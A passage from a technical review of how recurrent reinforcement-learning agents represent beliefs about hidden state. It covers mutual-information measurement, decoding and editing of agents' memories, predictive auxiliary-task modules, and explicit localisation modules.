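The agents are recurrent Q-networks. At each step, two recurrent layers of 32 units receive the last action and the new observation, and a weighted sum of their activity gives Q for all four actions. Except when exploring, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. It has no separate actor, and only the weighted sum comes after the recurrent layers, so those layers have to handle both belief and value. The researchers tried five types of recurrent unit, including the LSTM and the GRU, and trained each type four times on every task.

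The first task is the T-Maze, a corridor of 50 or 100 steps that ends in a junction. A treasure with a reward of 4 lies either up or down from the junction. The agent learns the direction at its starting square and then sees only "corridor" until it reaches the junction, so it has to remember the first observation. In a harder version, a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 30% of the time, so the agent can no longer be sure how far it has come.

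In the second task, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a map towards a summit. It observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so it does best to climb quickly and keep to the ridges. In a variant called Varying Mountain Hike, the agent starts facing a random direction that it can't observe.

The maze has few enough states to compute the exact belief with Bayes' rule. For the mountain, the researchers used a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large set of guesses about the state, called particles. The filter moves each particle as the action might have moved the agent, including random noise. It then gives more weight to particles that make the new altitude reading likely, and draws the next set from these particles in proportion to their weights.

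### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden state h and a belief b, it is the average of

log₂ [p(h, b) ÷ (p(h) × p(b))]

where p(h, b) is the probability of finding the two together. It is zero if they are unrelated. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

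An agent's memory can contain more information about its belief than about the world. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard one sound and remembers it. Its belief assigns probability 0.85 to one side or the other, and the sound determines which, so the memory contains a full bit about the belief. It contains only 0.39 bits about the tiger's true location, because the sound is wrong 15% of the time.

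The formula requires probabilities that nobody knows for a trained network, so Lambrechts and colleagues used a method called MINE (mutual information neural estimator). It trains a second network to give a score to pairs of hidden states and beliefs. Some pairs are real, meaning that both come from the same moment. The others are shuffled, with a belief from a different moment. The estimate, in natural-log units, is

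mean score of real pairs − ln(mean of e^score over shuffled pairs)

Training adjusts the scoring network to make this number as large as possible. With unlimited data, the number cannot exceed the true mutual information, and it equals that value if the scores are good enough.

For example, suppose a memory perfectly records whether the treasure is up or down, which is one bit of information. Real pairs always match, and shuffled pairs match half the time. If the scoring network gives 2 to a match and 0 to a mismatch, the estimate is 2 − ln(0.5e² + 0.5) = 0.57 nats, or 0.82 bits. A score of 5 for a match raises the estimate to 0.99 bits.

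With limited data, the estimate can also be too high, because the researchers computed it on the same 10,000 pairs that trained the scoring network. The maze without random moves provides a check, because the belief there is always certain and the information therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about which state the agent is in. The 50-step maze has 102 non-terminal states, which an optimal agent visits equally often, so the maximum is log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits there, and about 7.0 out of 7.66 in the 100-step maze.

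### Information and reward

The information and the return both rose during training in every task. The table gives the correlation between them, using measurements from all five types of network throughout training.

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
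| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these figures alone don't show that better beliefs lead to better actions. Comparing networks at the same stage of training gives better evidence. LSTMs performed poorly in the T-Maze and contained less information about the belief than the other types of network. In the 100-step maze, one type of network overtook another in average return after about 2,000 episodes, and also overtook it in information about the belief.

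A poor agent could also score low because it goes to fewer places. If it never got beyond the first 10 squares, it would visit at most 20 states, and its memory could contain no more than 4.3 bits about the belief, however good the memory was. To see whether their results would generalise, Lambrechts and colleagues measured this information in GRU agents while random actions replaced some or all of the agents' own choices. With fully random actions, the states visited don't depend on what the agent has learned. The information still rose during training, so the memory itself must have changed. The information was lower when the actions were more random.

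In the T-Maze without random moves, every agent that reached the best return had at least 5 bits of information about the belief in its memory. With random moves, the minimum was about 4.5 bits. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information, but acting well in this maze requires much less than these agents had. Without random moves, an agent can go right until it sees the junction and then turn towards the treasure. An agent that remembered only the treasure's direction and its current observation would have about 1.3 bits in its memory.

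The extra information probably comes from learning Q. With a discount factor of 0.98, the value of the best action rises from 1.46 at the start to 4 at the junction, while the observation stays the same throughout the corridor. A network must track its position to predict these values, even though position doesn't affect its choice of action. Lambrechts and colleagues also point out that Q generally requires a more detailed summary of the past than the best policy does.

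They expect similar results for agents with a separate actor and critic. The T-Maze gives a reason to doubt this for the actor, which could choose its actions with little more than one bit, while the critic needed six. The amount of belief information in an undivided agent may therefore depend on whether it is trained to predict value or only to choose actions.

### Losing irrelevant information

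To test whether the agents would track hidden variables that don't affect reward, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four of them to each task. Each variable drifts at random, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it at every step. The drift and the reading error both have a variance of 1, so a Kalman filter could track the variable with a gain that starts at 0.50 and settles at about 0.62. A recurrent network could presumably learn to do the same, but it would earn no reward for it.

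During training, the GRU agents' memory came to hold more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. In the T-Maze, both changes continued long after the agents had reached the best policy. In the mountain task, agents with more irrelevant variables took longer to reach their best policy.

With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the memory still contained more information about them than about the maze. These variables drift freely and are much harder to predict than a position in a corridor, so even a poor record of them can contain many bits of information. The network also receives readings of them at every step, and training does not directly penalise it for letting some of that information into memory.

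The other types of network mostly followed the same pattern. The exception was the BRC, which is designed for long-lasting memory. In the T-Maze, its information about irrelevant variables didn't fall even when there was only one such variable. With four irrelevant variables, its information about the maze didn't rise and its return stayed low.

An undivided network can therefore become selective without a designer specifying what to store. Selectivity is different from functional specialisation, in which different parts of the memory do different jobs. The measurement can't show whether the memory is specialised in this way because it covers the memory as a whole.

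### What an amount of information leaves open

A memory can hold the maximum information about a belief and still be hard to read, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible scrambling of the memory. Suppose one unit in a T-Maze agent records whether the number of steps so far is odd. A second unit is on if that number is odd and the treasure is up, or if it is even and the treasure is down. Together the two units determine the treasure's direction exactly, so the memory contains the full bit of information about it. But neither unit alone helps locate the treasure, and no linear decoder can combine them correctly.

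It can also have the maximum without computing a belief. A memory could store the raw evidence and leave whatever reads it to compute the estimate, as could happen in the modular navigation critic. Lambrechts and colleagues write that the network "implements a filter" whose output encodes the belief, but their measurement can't rule out that the network only stores the evidence.

Total mutual information also doesn't show where the information is. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. Decoders could tell perfectly whose turn it was both before and after training, so mutual information with the player's turn would have stayed the same. In the middle of the network, however, training moved this information away from the direction in which activity varied most. Pushing the activity along the reorganised direction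 did not by itself determine the model's move.

Recurrent agents have the same problem with uncertainty, because an ordinary hidden state has no designated part that represents it. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes storing the best estimate and its uncertainty separately and giving both quantities to the policy and the value calculation.

### Position and context in the same units

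Information about two variables can be cleanly separated even when every unit contributes to both. Suppose one unit's activity is p + c and another's is p − c, where p is position and c is context. Half their sum is p, and half their difference is c. Changing the context moves the activity at right angles to the direction that encodes position, so the position estimate stays the same. But removing either unit would damage both estimates, and an experimenter looking for separate groups of units would find none.

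Neuroscientists reported a similar arrangement in 2023, in recurrent networks modelling part of the mouse brain. Each network had 248 units. It had to compute its position on a circular track from the velocity it received at each step, and store which of two contexts it was in, using brief signals that switched the context. After 300 steps, the context was always correct and the position was off by about 8° on average.

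The network's activity formed two rings, one for each context, and position around each ring corresponded to position on the track. The direction from one ring to the other was at right angles to the plane that encoded position. Many individual units responded to both position and context, as in the two-unit example.

The rings were also closely aligned, so switching context shifted the activity by roughly the same amount in the same direction wherever the network was on the track. The task did not require this alignment, because a linear readout of position uses only two of the 248 dimensions of activity, and the rings could have differed freely in the other 246. The researchers suggest that training produced the simpler arrangement because it lets an input signal switch the context in a single step. The alignment was not perfect, and the size and direction of the shift varied somewhat around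 the track.

To study how the network maintains its estimates, the researchers searched one trained network for patterns of activity that stay the same without input, and found 988. About 60% lay on the two rings, where activity can rest at any position. The others lay between the rings and were unstable, so activity near them moved quickly towards one context or the other. The geometry extended to harder tasks, with three rings arranged as an equilateral triangle for three contexts, and doughnut-shaped surfaces instead of rings for two-dimensional positions.

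The network took no actions and received no rewards, so it was not a reinforcement-learning agent. Training gave it the correct position and context at every step, and the separate targets for these two variables may have led it to represent them separately. The context signals were also unambiguous, so the network had little need to represent doubt about them.

Belief and value may be harder to separate in this way than position and context, which were independent of each other, because an agent's value depends on its belief. In the T-Maze, each step towards the junction changes both the agent's position and its expected return. An undivided agent could still encode belief and value in different directions, but a decoder would find it harder to tell them apart because they change together in ordinary behaviour.

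### Collisions and maps in a blind agent

Undivided agents trained only on reward can also develop readable internal states. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The blind agents received only their own location and heading and the location of the goal. They reached the goal in 95% of trials in new houses, although their routes were far from the shortest.

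The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when they tried to move forward and their location changed less than it should have. A linear decoder identified from the LSTM's activity whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy. When Wijmans and colleagues penalised the decoder for using many units and kept only the 10 with the largest weights, out of 3,072, accuracy was still 96%. Information about this hidden event could therefore be read from a very small part of an undivided memory, though other units may also have contained it.

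The researchers could also decode maps of the house's free space. These maps kept what was relevant to reaching the goal and left out detours, much as the Q-networks lost information about variables that did not affect reward.

To test whether this memory was useful for navigation, Wijmans and colleagues transplanted an agent's memory at the end of a journey into a second agent, which then had to make the same journey or its reverse. The second agent did much better than without the transplant, and it took shortcuts that avoided the first agent's detours. The memory therefore contained information that a network could act on, which decoding alone can't establish. But because a transplant replaces the whole memory at once, it can't show which part of the activity represents a wall, or whether changing that part would make an agent walk around a wall that isn't there.

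### Editing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made more precise edits to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is model-free, meaning that it has no explicit model of the world for simulating its actions. Its three recurrent layers each hold 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the agent updates these numbers three times before each move.

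Bush and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict, from each square's 32 numbers, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. They scored each decoder with F1, which is 1 if the decoder finds every case of a class with no false alarms. Decoders that saw only the contents of the square averaged 0.23 for the agent's path and 0.25 for the boxes across the four directions and "never". Decoders that saw the agent's activity scored between 0.80 and 0.93.

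A linear decoder has a set of weights for each answer, and Bush and colleagues used these weights to edit the agent's activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

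| Layer | Path decoder (F1) | Path edits that worked | Random edits | Box decoder (F1) | Box edits that worked | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 0.87 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 0.93 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 0.87 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in several cases, though their success varied widely between random vectors. Just disturbing the activity on the short route can apparently be enough to send the agent the other way. The box edits in the third layer are especially good evidence because random edits there almost never worked.

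Decoder accuracy did not reliably predict where edits would work. The box decoders for the first and third layers were equally accurate, but edits succeeded 56% of the time in one layer and 81% in the other. Edit strength may explain part of this difference. Bush and colleagues found that edits failed when they were too weak to change the plan or strong enough to push activity outside its normal range, and the best strength may differ between layers.

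The researchers also edited the agent's plan to help it. In another 200 levels, the agent always made an early push that blocked a corridor, unless they forced it to wait a few steps first. With the edits, it solved some of these levels without the wait. This improvement is harder to explain as mere disruption, though some edits, such as those to the box plan in the second layer, did no better than random ones.

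These experiments reach the highest grade of readability, but for a plan rather than a belief. They decode what the agent is going to do and how its actions will move the boxes. The agent sees the whole Sokoban board, so it has no hidden state to estimate.

### Editing a belief

In some experiments from 2026, researchers changed what language-model agents believed or remembered about their surroundings. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), the agents sometimes kept a false belief after observing evidence that contradicted it. When the researchers corrected these beliefs by hand, decoders showed that the agents' internal states had moved towards the truth, and the agents completed more tasks. This links the beliefs to behaviour, although the corrections also gave the agents information that they had failed to use.

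*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a case in which readable information had little effect. In language-model agents that issue file-handling commands, the researchers copied activity from one run into another at the last position before the command and measured how much this changed the agent's choice. Copying only the directions that were best for reading a file's state produced at most 2% of the effect of copying all the activity at that position. Copying a direction fitted to the action itself produced most of the effect. The file's state could still have influenced the choice earlier in the network's processing.

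The T-Maze would be a simple place to run such a test on a recurrent agent. Halfway along the corridor, an experimenter could edit the activity that encodes the treasure's direction so that it encodes "down" instead of "up". If the agent uses that activity, it should turn down at the junction. A second edit could move the agent's estimate of its position 10 squares closer to the junction. The predicted value of going right should then rise by about 22%, but an agent that makes no random moves should still walk on until it sees the junction. An experimenter who watched only the agent's route would wrongly conclude that it did not use its estimated position.

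## Several belief modules, each with its own training signal

Most of the agents described so far learned what to remember from reward alone. A designer can instead train a memory module on its own task, such as predicting what the agent will see next, and can prevent reward from changing the module. The modular critic kept belief and value in separate modules by withholding memory or inputs. This method leaves memory and inputs in place and restricts what the memory module learns from.

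### Three routes for the training signal

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would rise if the weight rose slightly. For a weight θ in a memory module, the calculation runs backwards from the error to the module's activity h, and from h to θ. Let L_R be the error in choosing actions and estimating value, L_P the error in the prediction task, and β the importance that the designer gives to prediction. The gradient for θ is then one of the following:

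Reward only: (∂L_R/∂h) × (∂h/∂θ)

Reward plus prediction: (∂L_R/∂h + β × ∂L_P/∂h) × (∂h/∂θ)

Prediction only: β × (∂L_P/∂h) × (∂h/∂θ)

The reward and prediction tasks can change the same memory in opposite directions. Suppose that raising one unit's activity changes the reward error at a rate of −0.30 and the prediction error at a rate of +0.50, and that the prediction error is weighted by β = 0.1. With both signals, the total rate is −0.30 + 0.05 = −0.25, so training raises the activity. With prediction only, the rate is +0.05, so training lowers it.

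Designers get the third case with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes h forward unchanged but passes no gradient back. The part of the network that chooses actions still reads the memory and learns from reward, but only the prediction task trains the memory.

A stop-gradient does not keep information about value out of the memory. In the T-Maze, for example, a module that tracked the agent's position to predict the junction would also contain most of what a value decoder needs. Reward also influences the module indirectly, because it shapes the agent's actions, which determine the observations the module learns to predict.

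Prediction alone can produce a useful memory. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) trained agents to predict how random features of the image would change after various sequences of actions. With the reward gradient blocked, these agents outperformed an ordinary actor-critic agent across 49 Atari games. On 12 three-dimensional tasks that required memory, they matched its final performance.

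An example from the same study shows how the prediction task determines what a module can distinguish. An agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid and predicts whether its moves will hit a wall. To predict one move ahead, it only needs to know which walls, if any, are next to it. This divides the 49 squares into nine groups: four corners, four edges and the interior. Zheng and colleagues found the same grouping in the agent's learned values, although the true values differed within each group. Predicting three moves ahead separates all seven columns, because an agent that moves left three times hits the wall three times from the first column, twice from the second, once from the third and never from the fourth. Moves to the right separate the other three columns, and the same applies to rows. With three-move predictions, the error in the learned values fell to zero.

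### Decoding uncertainty from a predictive module

Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, tested whether a module trained only on prediction would represent both a best guess and its uncertainty. Their agents moved at random and received no reward. A GRU combined the observations and actions into a memory. In one method, a second GRU started from that memory and received the agent's next actions, up to 30 of them. A classifier then had to distinguish the image the agent saw after those actions from one chosen at random.

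To read the memory, the researchers trained a separate network to assign a probability to every possible position and orientation. A stop-gradient prevented this decoder's training from changing the memory. The decoder's loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct position and orientation. Hennig and colleagues later used the same measure, with the sign reversed, to score their state decoders.

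Guo and colleagues built two parallel hallways that the agent could not tell apart from inside. The decoder assigned probability to both hallways until the agent could see out of the end of the hallway, then immediately settled on the correct one. In a simple grid room, where the agent saw only the 5 × 5 area around it, the decoded belief at first ruled out only positions incompatible with the agent's past moves. At step 32 a wall came into view and the belief narrowed to three neighbouring positions, then took about 20 more steps to settle on one.

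A spread of probabilities can also mean that the agent has forgotten something it saw, such as which hallway it was in. The grid room gives some evidence against this, because once the decoded position became certain, it stayed certain for the rest of the episode. A stricter test would compare the decoded probabilities with the exact belief at every step, as Hennig and colleagues did for their reward predictors. The grid is small enough for this test, but the published results for it are only example pictures.

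The decoder also supplied some of the answers itself. It accurately located objects in a room where they were always in the same places, probably by memorising those places. In environments where the objects changed places each episode, the memory seemed to contain almost nothing about them.

Objects mattered little for predicting what the agent would see, so the researchers built a room in which touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point. The decoder's penalty for object positions was 0.086 in this room and 0.164 in a similar room where the objects did nothing. In the first room, the memory kept the objects' positions after the agent turned away. When the agent had seen only one of two objects, the decoder also ruled out some locations for the other, so the memory had recorded some of the places where the unseen object was not.

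### What the prediction task leaves out

Position and orientation are also easier to decode from a module that has learned to predict further ahead. In a maze, the decoder's penalty for the two was 0.638 when the module was trained to predict one step ahead and 0.182 when it was trained to predict up to 30. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*. The last few images are usually enough to predict the next one, so the prediction error hardly depends on older memories and provides almost no gradient for storing them. Predicting what lies around several corners requires knowledge of the layout.

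Gregor and colleagues compared prediction tasks in a simulated city with randomly placed buildings. Modules trained to pick out the correct future image gave the best readings of the agent's position but poor maps of the city, while modules trained to generate the future image gave the best maps. The researchers suggest that an accurate position is enough to tell one moment from another, so the first task does little to train a module to store the buildings. Two modules that could both be called "belief" modules can therefore store different parts of the world, depending on what their tasks require.

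A training target can also leave out uncertainty. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) extends the tiger problem to two players. The first player listens at the doors and, if the tiger growls, learns for certain where it is. The second player can hear whether there was a growl but not where it came from, and has to predict whether the first player will open a door.

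The second player needs a belief about the first player's belief. If it learns by predicting single guesses drawn from that belief, half of them will be "left" after a growl, because the tiger is on the left half the time, and half after silence, because the first player doesn't know where the tiger is. Groups of ten guesses differ between the two cases. All ten are "left" with probability 0.5 after a growl, but with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, after silence. Agents that learned from groups of ten solved the game, and those that learned from single guesses failed.

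### Separate memories for reward and belief

Moreno and colleagues also trained agents on a version of rock, paper, scissors in which two players move around a grid collecting items. Each player sees only a small area, and the reward depends on what both players have collected, so an agent has to work out what its opponent is gathering.

The agent has two GRUs that receive the same observations. One learns from reward, and the other learns to predict the opponent's hidden collection, which the researchers reveal during training. Stop-gradients keep the two training signals separate, while the actor and critic read both memories. The researchers say they "empirically saw" that decoupling the signals helped, but they report no comparison with a single GRU trained on both.

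The main comparison keeps both GRUs and changes the training signal. Baseline agents, whose GRUs both learned from reward only, earned clearly less than agents whose second GRU learned to predict the opponent's collection, so having two recurrent modules was not enough. Agents that learned to predict the opponent's observations and actions also did poorly. The benefit therefore came from a prediction target that suited the game.

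The separation works in only one direction. Reward doesn't train the belief GRU, but the reward GRU receives every observation and can form its own estimate of the opponent's collection. The actor might rely on that estimate instead of the belief GRU's. Researchers could test this by removing each GRU in turn, or by editing the belief GRU's activity to represent a different collection and checking whether the agent gathers different items.

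### Seven belief modules in one agent

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020) divided an agent's memory much further in *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*. The agent has to reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar house, using a colour camera and a sensor that reports its position and heading relative to the start. Since it doesn't need to estimate where it is, its memory is useful mainly for keeping track of obstacles and places it has already tried.

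The agent has seven recurrent modules, all GRUs, which the researchers call "belief modules". Each has its own prediction task, known as an auxiliary task because it supports the main one. Five modules learn to recognise the correct future image after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 further actions. Another learns to identify the action taken between two images, and the last learns to estimate how many steps apart two images were.

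An attention mechanism merges the modules. At each step it computes a key k from the current image and compares it with each module's activity hᵢ:

scoreᵢ = (hᵢ · k) ÷ √7

It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted sum of the seven activities. A single layer turns this sum into action probabilities and a value.

No stop-gradient blocks the reward signal, so this is the second of the three cases. Each module's share of the reward gradient is roughly proportional to its attention weight. In early versions, the weights collapsed onto one module within half a million steps. The other six could no longer affect the agent's actions and learned almost entirely from prediction. Ye and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that favours spreading attention across the modules.

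They measured performance with SPL (success weighted by path length). A failed trial scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route. For example, an agent that travels 12.5 m to the goal when the shortest route is 10 m scores 0.8. All the agents had a similar number of weights and trained for 40 million steps.

| Agent | Average SPL during training | Best SPL |
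|---|---|---|
| One module, no prediction task | 0.422 | 0.545 |
| One module, 16-step task | 0.514 | 0.663 |
| One module, all seven tasks | 0.532 | 0.696 |
| Seven modules, equal weights | 0.539 | 0.696 |
| Seven modules, attention | 0.565 | 0.698 |
| Seven modules, attention kept spread out | 0.594 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement in the best score came from the prediction tasks. Dividing the memory mainly made learning faster, as in Zhang and colleagues' navigation agents.

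Some of the gain did not depend on using the separate modules. In a version with only the five image-recognition tasks, the researchers forced the agent to read one module throughout. Its best SPL was 0.698, compared with 0.695 when it could choose among the five. The four unread modules could help only by training the visual network that all five shared.

### Masking the modules

To find out what each module contributed, Ye and colleagues masked some of the seven modules in one trained agent so that attention ignored them.

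| Modules available | SPL |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.712 |
| All except the 16-step module | 0.706 |
| All except the 8-step module | 0.233 |
| Only the 8-step module | 0.225 |
| Only the 1-step module | 0.143 |

Masking any single module except the 8-step one changed the score little, and masking the 1-step module slightly raised it. The researchers suggest that these six modules held redundant, generic information. Without the 8-step module, the agent did much worse than the baseline with no prediction tasks. But the 8-step module was not enough by itself, and scored about the same as the other six together.

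The damage shows that the agent depended on the 8-step module, but not that the module contained a particular belief. Masking a module removes its information, but it also shifts the input to the final layer. Suppose that one unit always has an activity of −0.1 in each of six modules and 0.6 in the 8-step module. With equal weights, the average is 0. Without the 8-step module, the average becomes −0.1, a value that the final layer never received in training. The agent could then fail even though the missing activity never varied and so carried no information. Replacing a module's activity with its own average would separate the effect of losing information from the effect of shifting the input.

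A small effect from masking one module is also ambiguous. If two modules both store information about a dead end, masking either one alone does no harm, even though the agent needs that information. Detecting this redundancy requires masking modules in pairs, and there are 21 pairs.

The attention weights did not show which module mattered. The agent attended very often to the 16-step module, particularly when turning, yet masking that module in what appears to be the same agent lowered performance by only 0.006. When the agent stopped, it nearly always favoured the 1-step and 2-step modules. Agents from other training runs of the same design favoured different modules, such as the 4-step one. Ye and colleagues concluded that the auxiliary tasks "do not consistently determine the expertise".

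Within each area of a house, the same module also tended to receive the most attention. In another version, modules trained on reward alone, without auxiliary tasks, still showed distinct patterns of use. These modules had the same design and training signal, so the differences must have come from their random initial weights. Distinct use is therefore weak evidence that separate prediction tasks have produced separate beliefs. The current image also helps set the attention weights, so the pattern by location may partly reflect what the rooms look like. In some houses, for example, the module for judging the time between images seemed to receive more attention when a bed was in view.

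### Memory length in the ObjectNav agent

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, applied the same architecture to a harder task: finding an object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar house. Their agent has six modules with six prediction tasks. One of the new tasks is to predict how many new areas the agent will enter over the next 16 steps, which in principle requires a record of everywhere it has been. The researchers kept the attention weights nearly equal, so the merged memory is close to an average of the modules.

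This time one property did follow the task. The researchers looked for each module's fixed points, as Hennig and colleagues later did, and measured how quickly activity returns to them after a small disturbance. If a disturbance shrinks by a factor λ at each step, its time constant is

τ = 1 ÷ |ln λ|

A factor of 0.90 gives a time constant of about 9 steps, and 0.99 gives about 99. The researchers counted how many directions of activity in each module had a time constant above 10 steps. The ranking of the modules was fairly consistent across six agents, which differed in their actions, rewards or prediction tasks. The module that predicted new areas had the longest memory. Modules trained on the other tasks had shorter memories than modules with no prediction task.

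This is better evidence of specialisation than the attention patterns, because the same task had a similar effect in several agents. But it concerns only how long a module remembers, not what. Linear decoders could partly recover the elapsed time and the largest view of the target object so far, though how well they did so varied widely between modules. Decoding worked less well from the merged memory than from the individual modules. Averaging can cause this, since a variable's effects may cancel out if it raises a unit's activity in one module and lowers it in another.

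The decoders recovered almost nothing about the type of room or how long the agent had spent in its current area. Elapsed time alone predicted both better than any module did. One module was trained to predict new areas, but its prediction task received the time spent in the current area as a separate input. The module therefore did not need to store that time, which shows that a task's name can be misleading about what its module stores.

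The study also compared the agent with an undivided one that had a single large GRU and no prediction tasks. In unseen houses, the divided agent found the object in 34.4% of trials and the undivided agent in 30.4%. Because the agents differed in both respects, the comparison can't show how much the division or the prediction tasks contributed.

### From a damaged agent to a named belief

The masking experiment supports a limited form of functional specialisation, since in one trained agent the other six modules could not replace what one module did. It does not show what that module represents. SPL combines exploring, avoiding obstacles and stopping into one number, so the drop to 0.233 could reflect the loss of any of these abilities. Better evidence would be one module whose removal made the agent return to dead ends but did not affect its stopping, and another whose removal did the reverse.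 Ye and colleagues trained four agents of each type, so repeating the masking on the other three could also have shown whether the 8-step module was special in general or only in that agent.

The word "belief" is also doubtful for these modules because reward trains all of them and only one layer follows the merged memory, so the modules do much of the computation of value. The word fits the predictive modules of Guo and colleagues better, since no reward reached them and their decoded uncertainty changed sensibly with the evidence. The results of Kuo and colleagues also favour prediction as a training signal.

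In the ObjectNav study, the agent sometimes approached its target and then walked past it, possibly because its memory of elapsed time indicated that it could still earn rewards for exploring. Ye and colleagues tried to correct this by editing the modules' representation of time along the decoder's direction, so that the episode seemed nearly over. The edits were unstable, and the researchers could not fix the fault without making the agent worse overall. They could read time from the modules, but editing it did not give them control over the behaviour they thought it explained.

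## Modules built to output an explicit estimate

A designer can prescribe what a module outputs, such as a probability for every position on a map, instead of training the module on a task and then decoding what it has learned. Anyone can read such an output directly, but whether its numbers are correct depends largely on how the designer trains the module.

### From a camera image to a move

In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Brunner, Richter and colleagues (2017) built an agent that has to find the exit of an unfamiliar maze. It receives a first-person picture, a rough compass reading and a map on which an X marks the exit. The map does not show where the agent is.

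The agent's four modules work in sequence. The first turns the picture and compass reading into a small overhead map of the walls in view.

The localisation cell comes next and is the agent's only memory. It keeps a patch of map built from earlier views, shifts the patch to allow for the agent's estimated movement, and adds the new view. It then slides the patch across the full map and scores the match at every location. An exponential function turns the scores into probabilities. If two places score 5.0 and 4.6 and all others score far lower, their probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40.

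For each location, a planning module finds the first step of the shortest route to the exit, then weights that step by the probability that the agent is there. If the route leads north from one of the two places and east from the other, the output is 0.60 for north and 0.40 for east. If it leads north from both, the output is north, even though the agent doesn't know which place it is in.

The last module is a memoryless network that chooses the action and estimates value. Its inputs are the suggested direction, the distance to the exit, the compass reading, the last reward, and the entropy of the position probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. It does not receive the picture or the map. On a scale where 1 means that all 3,969 locations in the largest maze are equally likely, the entropy is 0.08 when two locations have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. During training, the agent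 receives a small reward for lowering the entropy and another for moving in the suggested direction. It may therefore turn to look for a feature that distinguishes the two locations before it sets off.

Brunner and colleagues gave each module its own training error and blocked gradients at the boundaries between modules. The localisation cell learned from the agent's true position, which the simulator supplied during training. The agent trained on mazes of up to 13 × 13 cells. When tested on new mazes, it found the exit in all mazes up to 9 × 9 and in 91% of 21 × 21 mazes.

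The cell's output has the form of a belief, but one of its two position losses rewards overconfidence. The first is the same logarithmic penalty that Guo and colleagues used, which favours honest probabilities. The second is the distance between the true position and the probability-weighted average position. Suppose the evidence supports 0.60 and 0.40 for two places 10 cells apart, and the cell outputs q for the likelier one. The average distance is then

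0.60 × 10(1 − q) + 0.40 × 10q = 6 − 2q

which is smallest when q is 1. If the two losses count equally, the best output is about 0.85 instead of 0.60. The published results consist of success rates, step counts and example pictures, so they don't show whether the trained cell was overconfident.

### Replacing a module by the true value

When such an agent fails, an engineer can replace one module's output with the correct answer and run the agent again. If the agent succeeds when given its true position, the localisation cell was probably at fault. If it still fails, the fault is more likely in the planning or the choice of action. Brunner and colleagues point out that their design makes such replacements easy.

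Blocking the gradients makes the result easier to interpret, because no module has learned to distort its output to suit the next one. The last module may still have adapted to the others, since it learned from their imperfect directions and entropies. An agent that is suddenly given its exact position also has an entropy of zero from the first step, which would have been unusual in training.

Brunner and colleagues report a less specific comparison. They trained a new agent consisting only of the last module, with the true position and the best direction as inputs. It needed far fewer steps than the full agent, mainly because it didn't have to turn around to work out where it was. This comparison measures the total number of extra steps the full agent takes because it doesn't know its position, but it can't show which module caused a particular failure.

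In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-manipulation controller on the true state of a simulated robot and its surroundings. They then froze the controller and trained a network to estimate the missing parts of the state from camera images. They also trained other networks to imitate the controller's actions directly. On a task in which a robot hand turns a cube, the frozen controller succeeded 79% of the time with estimated states, while the best network that imitated from images succeeded less than 1% of the time. A network that imitated from the true state also failed, so better vision would not have made imitation work.

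An agent can also compute a correct belief and then lose information when passing it to the policy. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) kept the belief calculation fixed and varied only the encoder that compressed the belief for the policy. In one task, the agent had to name a hidden number between 1 and 50, and the evidence ruled out either all odd or all even numbers. With one type of encoder, the agent succeeded 22% of the time when the encoder learned from reward alone, 62% when it had first learned to reconstruct the belief, and 87% when it had first learned to predict the probability of each number. The belief was exact throughout, so the fault lay in how the policy read it, and substituting the true belief would have changed nothing.

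### A Bayesian filter made of network layers

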